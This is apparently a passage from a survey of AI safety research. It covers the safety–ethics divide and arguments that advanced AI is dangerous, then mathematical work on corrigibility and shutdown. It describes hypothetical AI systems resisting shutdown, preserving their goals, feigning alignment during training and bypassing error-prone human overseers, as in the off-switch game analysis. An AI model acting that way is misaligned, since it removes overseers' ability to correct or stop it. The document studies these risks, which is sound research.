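Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. The study's best-known figure, from the abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table counts authors, not papers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the share was still 86.4%, so almost all of the concentration comes from the ordinary structure of academic networks, in which a few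 people have very many co-authors. It would appear between almost any two large groups of researchers in the same network.

The divide in their data on distance between researchers is also less stark than their word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were this close, so ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another. Safety researchers were better connected among themselves, at 23.6% of pairs.

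AI ethics and AI safety papers can also discuss or ignore each other's field regardless of who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 59 papers seriously tried to combine the two fields' concerns.

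Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement, but their method counts a paper as disengaged whenever that discussion is absent. A paper on classifiers for noisy data would count as disengaged even if its authors had no reason to mention ethics. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

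About 31% of the papers that tried to join the safety and ethics fields dealt with moral reasoning, as did about the same share of those that attacked the other side, compared with 10% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the 59 papers that tried to join the fields dealt with robustness, a subject of 20% of the papers that did not engage. Safety and ethics researchers therefore engage with each other mainly over whose values an AI system should follow, and seldom over engineering, where their measures can conflict. For example, methods for reducing toxic language have made models' predictions less fair to marginalised groups.

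### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

The ethics side's main objection is that concern about extinction diverts limited money, talent and public attention from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Proponents argue that extinction is speculative, while biased decisions and surveillance happen now and mostly affect people with little power. They add that these people may never get justice if society has to remove the speculative danger first.

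Some ethics researchers add that people who fear losing control of AI assume an ability that deployed systems often lack. This objection weakens as the systems become more capable. Others suspect the motives of companies that warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Warning that a product could endanger the world also advertises its power and lets the company present itself as the responsible developer.

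Ethics papers reject the other side's whole framing more often than safety papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 1.48% of ethics papers as this kind of "radical confrontation", compared with 0.34% of safety papers.

Safety researchers usually reply that a catastrophe could be irreversible and that research takes years, so waiting for clear evidence of danger could mean starting too late. They also argue that the two causes don't have to compete. Many of their donors came to AI through concern about existential risk and might never have paid for work on algorithmic bias. Tools for understanding neural networks or blocking misuse can also help both.

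There is little evidence so far that concern about catastrophic AI crowds out concern about immediate harms. Ethics kept its share of accepted papers at the large machine-learning conferences while the safety share rose from almost nothing. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about catastrophic AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, neither result shows what legislators pay attention to or what large funders choose to support, and competition may be stiffer there than in public opinion.

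Safety researchers with an engineering background complain that calls for justice or inclusion, even if right, are seldom specific enough for an engineer to know what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An ethics researcher could answer that such calls are sometimes not meant to guide engineering, because the best remedy for a harmful system may be a new law or a decision not to use it.

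### The charge of insularity

Critics also say that people in the safety community listen too much to one another. The publication Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friendships and romantic relationships in a few cities. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at the companies whose models it tests, and it has hired people from organisations close to its donors. Such ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, even if everyone acts in good faith.

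The more serious worry is the quality of the research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's internal computations in detail. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the surge on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't read the older literature. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language. They warned that a small group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI soon may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

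Safety researchers who avoid academic venues mainly argue that publishing there is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is like three years in a slower field. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But when Krueger asked safety researchers in 2023 why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is close to what the critics allege.

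Findings from a close-knit community can still be correct, so the best test is whether outsiders check them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-teaming of its central claim. This is weak evidence of insularity because one person coded all ten papers, the study did not compare them with other machine-learning research, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

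The community at least invites criticism from its members. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, included a question about the community's big mistakes. The growing number of safety papers from researchers with no ties to the community should also make the field less insular, if the two groups read each other's work.

### Three institutional changes in 2024

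FHI and MIRI, the two early institutes, both stopped being major centres of conceptual research in 2024. Their reasons were different.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In his history of the institute, Anders Sandberg blames a poor fit between its fast, flexible way of working and the faculty's slow procedures. Sandberg worked there and is describing a dispute with his own employer, but nothing in his account suggests that the institute closed because its kind of research had failed. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the field had lost confidence in conceptual work.

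MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would turn to policy and public communication, because its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a dangerous system. A few months later, it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. Its agent foundations team left during the year to continue its work elsewhere, and a new team began to study how governments could verify and enforce a halt.

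MIRI's leaders judged that no technical research would be ready in time, so they moved to governance and advocacy without first having a successful period of empirical research. They had not concluded that experiments were better than theory, and their move only partly fits the common account of the field's history.

The third change came when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. The company had set up the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The case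 shows how far research at a company depends on the company's priorities, even after a public promise. Such research continued elsewhere, as Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work.

### The communities by 2026

People from all three organisations continued their work. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small non-profit. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, had already become independent in 2021. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI took their case to the general public in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

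Safety research also became more respectable in universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer it was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate came close to Harvard's. Company priorities kept shifting, and Google DeepMind scaled back some of its mechanistic interpretability research in late 2025. In China, several leading institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

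More non-researchers joined the wider movement, and in 2026 people protested in the streets against the race to build AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public fear and anger into political action. It was written after a violent attack, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned.

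Safety and ethics researchers also gained a shared venue, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which met for the second time in 2026. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through this conference, and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. But technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than sociotechnical or governance researchers did, even though the sample probably favoured people open to it. Interviewees liked the idea of a joint conference but thought this one still leaned towards safety, and one governance researcher said that the safety groups "have money and presence".

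## Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous

The field began with an argument that machines much more capable than people would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed it between 1965 and 2014 from four premises: AI could improve itself very quickly, a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, almost any goal makes survival and resources useful, and human values are very hard to specify. If all four hold, people could soon face a machine that is far more capable than they are, has the wrong goal and has reason to stop them from changing that goal.

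None of the four men had such a machine to examine, so they relied on reasoning alone. By 2024, critics had disputed every premise of their argument, and researchers had based a new version on how developers train language models.

### The intelligence explosion

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Singularity Institute, thought this might lead fairly quickly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find.

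In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows as the effort that goes into improving it (O, for optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (R, for recalcitrance), or dI/dt = O/R. While people do the work, O depends mainly on them. Once the system does most of the work itself, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I, intelligence grows exponentially when R is constant, and faster still when R falls. But if R also rises in proportion to I, O/R stays constant and intelligence grows linearly.

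In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest step also limits progress. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly, but the last tenth took as long as before because it involved building chips or running experiments, the project would go only ten times faster.

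Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument can reply that the chip industry did keep up its pace by adding researchers, and that AI makes this easier because programs, unlike engineers, can be copied. Nobody knows whether the extra effort would make up for the extra difficulty. But the other premises don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Machines that overtook people over several decades would still end up more capable, though a slow rise would leave more time to notice and correct problems.

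### The independence of intelligence and goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" rejected the Singularity Institute's original assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make the program better at losing, but would not lead it to start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, on the grounds that this was the right thing to do. Carlsmith adds that intelligent people have committed many atrocities, so intelligence does not seem to guarantee good behaviour in humans either.

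The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute because it is only a claim about what is possible. Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and goals could be independent in principle and still go together in practice. Developers train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, which could make decent goals much more common than strange ones. The thesis undercuts the assumption that an intelligent system must have good goals, but it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have a bad one.

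### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to share several instrumental goals unless their designers explicitly counteract them.

His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it choose better moves, so it has a reason to take computers from other people. Improving its own software would help it in every later game. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to prefer checkers.

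Omohundro supported this picture with a theorem from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, he explains that an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a measure of desirability, or others can exploit it. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. He thought that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses unless doing so took too many resources. He also allowed some exceptions to goal preservation. For instance, an agent might give itself a taste for revenge to deter others from attacking it.

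Bostrom developed these ideas into the thesis of instrumental convergence and concluded that creating a superintelligent machine would lead to existential catastrophe by default. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested whether this conclusion follows from the thesis by asking what a rational agent with random desires would do. He found that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping more options open.

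A simple case shows how the last of these works. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another lets an agent choose among three others. If the agent's preferences among the four outcomes are random, its favourite is one of the three 75% of the time, so it usually keeps its options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved related theorems for simplified agents. But Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and thought the biases he did find only weakly supported the prediction of catastrophe.

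Other philosophers have questioned the logic of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, notes that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither of the main existing accounts supports the alarming conclusion. In 2025, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenged even the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow had found. It argues that the relevant kind of irrationality is failing to pursue a goal one has, so an agent that drops a goal is not irrational for no longer pursuing it. If this is right, a rational machine might let people change its goals, though this is not guaranteed.

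The strength of these goals also matters. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, a country can seek power without destroying every rival, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system could seek power in the same limited way.

The best reply to Gallow is that random desires are a poor model of the goals of a commercial AI system. Companies want systems that can finish long and difficult tasks, and staying in operation and having enough computing power help with that. The tendency to seek power could therefore be strong in the systems that companies build even if it is weak across all possible goals. But companies can also train against it, so finding out how often real systems seek power will take evidence as well as argument.

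### Specifying human values

Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that leaving just one out of a machine's goals could ruin the result. For example, a machine that respected everything people care about except novelty might give them the same perfect experience over and over. Bostrom described machines that fulfil their goals in ways nobody wanted, such as making people smile by paralysing their faces. Omohundro's chess robot would have a similar problem if its designers told it to maximise an internal count of games won, because it could change the count without playing.

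An obvious objection is that nobody has to write human values down. In the FHI report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested training AI to predict what people would approve of. Novels, news, laws and advice columns record a vast range of human actions and other people's reactions to them. Language models have largely borne out this part of his proposal, since they can easily explain why someone who wants to smile more doesn't want a paralysed face.

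Bostrom had already answered that a superintelligent machine could understand what its designers meant and still not care, just as a con artist understands what a victim wants. The success of language models therefore changes the premise but does not refute it. The difficulty was once describing human values to a machine, and is now making sure that a machine that can describe them also acts on them.

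### Tools and services instead of agents

The early argument assumes that advanced AI will be an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the possibility of AI that works as a tool instead. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces this part of his critique. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but has no goal of its own. A more general tool could consider many possible actions, predict the result of each, score the results by the user's criteria and report the best one. The user would decide whether to follow the advice.

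Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a plan to cure a disease is harder to check than a driving route, because it might have thousands of consequences. The tool would have to decide which of them to mention, and to do this well it would need to know what people care about. The safeguard is also easy to remove, because a programmer can turn the tool into an agent by replacing the final instruction to report the best action with an instruction to carry it out.

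Drexler made a more detailed case for AI without a single powerful agent. Companies could automate research and development one task at a time, using separate systems to propose designs, test them and monitor the results. AI could then speed up its own development, much as Good imagined, without any one system rewriting itself. People would get general abilities from a collection of specialised services, including one that creates new services.

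A translation system shows why Drexler thought such services could be safe. It might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is to turn one text into another and then stop. A system with a task like this has no use for extra resources or a longer life. Drexler generalised the point using the orthogonality thesis. He argued that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a small, short-term one. He linked instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and surviving, to final goals of indefinite scope that concern the distant future.

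Drexler did not claim that AI services would be harmless, since they could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. His safety case also depends on companies choosing bounded tasks. Companies have since built many agents from language models because customers want software that finishes a job without constant help. Drexler's model allows agents with limited tasks, so these products don't refute it, but the limits become less reassuring as the tasks grow longer and less closely supervised.

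### The argument rebuilt for machine learning

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers restated the danger in terms of how AI systems are trained. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like" begins with the fact that machine learning works best on targets that people can measure. For example, a police force could train a system to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime, and the system might learn to discourage victims from reporting crimes. As AI took over more decisions, institutions would get better at reaching their targets and worse at serving the purposes behind them, until people could no longer correct the problem.

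Christiano also described a more abrupt failure. Training favours systems that perform well, and some might perform well because that is the best way to gain influence. Such systems would behave well until a war or other crisis gave them a reason to stop.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explained how a network could acquire a goal that nobody chose. An optimizer searches through possibilities for those that score well by some objective. The training algorithm, which the paper calls the base optimizer, searches for parameters that reduce the loss. The network it produces might also work by searching, for example by comparing plans and choosing the best, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's own objective match the one its developers trained it on.

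The two objectives could differ without anyone noticing. If developers trained a program to escape mazes in which every exit had a green sign, a program that looked for green signs would score perfectly in training but could go to the wrong place in a maze that also had green signs elsewhere. A more capable network might perform well for a more worrying reason, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. If its objective concerned the distant future, and it could detect that it was in training and predict that training would end, it could act as its developers wished so that they would not change its objective. This is a form of Omohundro's goal preservation, so the same objections apply.

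*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applied these ideas to systems trained with RLHF. Human raters reward answers that look good to them. A model that understood what the raters could check might therefore learn to exploit their mistakes. It might also develop goals that carried over to situations unlike its training, and pursue them by gaining power.

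This version of the argument does not require an intelligence explosion or a machine that takes instructions too literally, so it is harder to dismiss than Bostrom's. But it does not show that training will produce a harmful goal more often than a helpful one. That depends on the details of training, which experiments can measure.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

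| Premise | Probability | Running product | Final result if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
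| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Multiplying all six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Halving any one of them halves the result, to about 2.6%. Complete certainty about one premise would raise the total to at most 12.8%, so anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not must disagree with Carlsmith about several premises. For example, putting all six at 90% would give 53%.

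Many objections to the early argument fit into this calculation. Drexler's idea of AI services bears on the premise about incentives, which Carlsmith gives a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work. He doubts the alignment premise partly because developers may be able to train away much of the unwanted power-seeking once they look for it.

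Whether great damage leads to permanent disempowerment depends on how society responds. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, and these could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, much as accidents slowed the growth of nuclear power. But developers may respond to these failures with poor fixes. Penalising a system for lying, for example, might teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. Less careful companies might also deploy systems they knew to be unsafe and pressure others to follow.

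In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the probabilities of the same premises. Their group estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but much lower for the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. They disagreed with him more about whether society would let dangerous systems do lasting harm than about whether such systems would be built. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the overall risk at 1%. The two results can differ when a group's estimates are combined separately for each premise.

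Carlsmith treats his result as imprecise. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the alignment premise alone from 40% to 80% would be enough to produce that change.

Splitting a prediction into many steps can also bias it downwards. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and they may forget that later premises may be more likely if the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions, so this is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen without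 all six premises being true.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) says that the usual argument overlooks another route to catastrophe. The usual argument is about what she calls decisive risk, a single sudden and overwhelming catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The overlooked route is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until society passes a critical threshold.

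In her example, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society. Each seems manageable alone, but together they leave institutions too weak to survive a shock they could once have absorbed. If this is plausible, some AI ethics research also reduces existential risk, which weakens the distraction argument.

It is hard to show that the accumulated harm would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and dictatorships, and Kasirzadeh has to explain why they could not recover this time. The two types also overlap. Christiano's failure through measurable targets is gradual but still involves people losing control of AI, and Carlsmith's disempowerment can happen through many separate systems over time.

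### AI as a normal technology

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will probably change the world in the way electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work.

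Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished ability from power. An AI system gains power when people give it access to money, machines or decisions, and people can limit that access, monitor the system and install automatic shut-offs. A machine that took orders as literally as the one in Bostrom's examples would fail at simple jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. These arguments are reasons to lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises.

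The argument that gradual adoption limits the risks of AI is strongest for failures that people can see. A deceptively aligned system would do well at simple jobs, so people would come to trust it with important ones. Slow adoption in hospitals or banks would also give little protection if AI companies quickly adopted their own systems for research. Whether companies would limit access in time depends partly on competition, and the history of technology has examples that support either answer.

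### What argument alone can establish

Argument can show that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, since a single coherent example of an intelligent agent with a bad goal is enough to refute that guarantee. It can also expose a hidden assumption, as when Gallow asked how much of Bostrom's conclusion followed from rationality itself. Experimenters can also use arguments to decide what to look for. Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019, before language models were capable enough for a realistic test of it.

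No one can work out by argument alone how often training produces a harmful goal, how much AI speeds up research, or how governments respond to an accident. Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities correctly, but they are his own judgements, and other people can put different numbers into the same argument and get a result close to zero or well over 50%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no public example at that time of a misaligned system seeking power, so it had to rely on conceptual arguments for that part of the case.

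Conceptual work continued after experiments became possible. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published or accepted the papers by Thorstad and Sharadin as well as *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. In the early years, much of the debate took place in institute reports, talks and forum posts, and almost all the participants already took the danger seriously. By 2024, some of the most careful work on the argument came from academic philosophers who doubted parts of it.

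## Mathematical theory of safe agents

In the early 2010s, nobody could test the arguments about superintelligent machines by experiment, because no existing system was capable enough to resist its operators. Some researchers instead defined an idealised agent mathematically and tried to prove how it would behave, which forced them to define terms such as "power" and "shutdown" precisely.

MIRI published a programme of this kind, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain that most work on making smarter-than-human systems safe is difficult or impossible to begin without working designs for them, so they chose problems that almost any advanced system would face. They left out subjects that already had many researchers, such as program verification, and work that people could safely hand over to future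 AI systems.

They also doubted that testing would be enough once such systems existed. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution.

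Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim to the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal program that would search the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the ideal defines what practical chess programs approximate. MIRI wanted a similar theoretical foundation for general intelligence before anyone built it. Developers of language models then built broadly capable systems without such a theory, as Soares and Fallenstein had warned might happen.

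MIRI's research programme had six supporting papers, according to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). By 2016, even MIRI, the main centre of mathematical work, was planning a parallel agenda on machine learning, and an update that year gave the original agenda its present title to distinguish the two.

### Trusting a successor

An AI system that builds a more intelligent version of itself has to judge whether the new version will behave well. It can't predict everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* studied how an agent could reason reliably about a successor without predicting its every action.

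The simplest model is an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose it is about to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The agent knows that the successor will act only on proofs, but to approve the successor, it must also infer that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out that inference. If a formal system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that accepted this principle for every P could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent therefore can't establish in general that its methods of proof are reliable, whether it or a successor uses them. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

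Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* connects it to the problem of keeping goals similar through a long chain of agents, each created by the one before. MIRI found partial solutions in simplified models. Real AI systems don't choose actions by formal proof, so the obstacle may result from modelling them that way. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same difficulties also arise in early probabilistic versions of logic.

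### Uncertainty about mathematics

Probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed. It gives little help to someone who knows how a program works but has not had time to run it. The difficulty comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. But someone who has not calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

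*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a stock market, where a share in each statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Its criterion for good reasoning is roughly that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

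Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the price of such shares stayed at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share for each digit and would have to pay out on about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. The profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must move its price towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many other good properties follow from the same criterion. For example, the algorithm learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

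This was a substantial answer to one of the agenda's questions. But the algorithm uses computing power very inefficiently and does not choose actions, and its good properties may appear only after an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The shutdown button

A corrigible AI system accepts correction from its developers, including shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add that it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair safety measures or report that they have broken, and must preserve people's ability to correct any new systems it creates. The researchers wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, because a very capable agent with such an incentive might get around any barrier.

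They studied a small version of the problem in which an agent acts once, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

- shuts down if somebody presses the button
- does not try to prevent this
- does not try to get the button pressed
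- builds other agents only if they also obey the button
- otherwise does its normal work.

Simply adding a reward for shutdown does not work. If an agent expects 10 units of utility from normal work and 2 from shutting down, it has reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 20, it has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

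Stuart Armstrong's method of "utility indifference" adjusts an agent's reward for shutdown to match the utility it expects from continuing to work. The adjustment is the expected utility of normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button, minus the expected utility of shutdown if somebody does. The agent then won't give up any utility just to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

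Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this method. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery would have no reason to spend even a little extra time making the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the adjustment compensates the agent for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown.

The other fault is that the adjustment can lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility of normal work, given an unpressed button, is 10. The adjustment makes shutdown worth the same amount, so the agent values the plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though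 the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They left the shutdown problem "wide-open".

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to value human correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

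Suppose the action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Deferring then has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

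Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Good actions that the person allows add 2.4(1 − e) to the value of deferring, and bad actions that the person allows subtract 2.4e, for a total of 2.4(1 − 2e). The advantage disappears at e = 1/2, when the person does no better than a coin toss. The table compares this robot with one that is certain the action is worth +4.

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring for the uncertain robot (acting is worth 0) | Value of deferring for the certain robot (acting is worth 4) |
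|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.92 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing from deferring to a person, even one who never errs, because the person can't tell it anything it doesn't already believe. If the person errs at rate e, deferring lowers the robot's expected payoff by 4e. Deferring can also be worse for a robot that is only nearly certain. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot does better by bypassing them once it is more than about 93% sure that the action is good.

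A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, with one setting of their formula, the person would wrongly stop the +4 action 12% of the time but wrongly allow the −6 action only 5% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 2.0.

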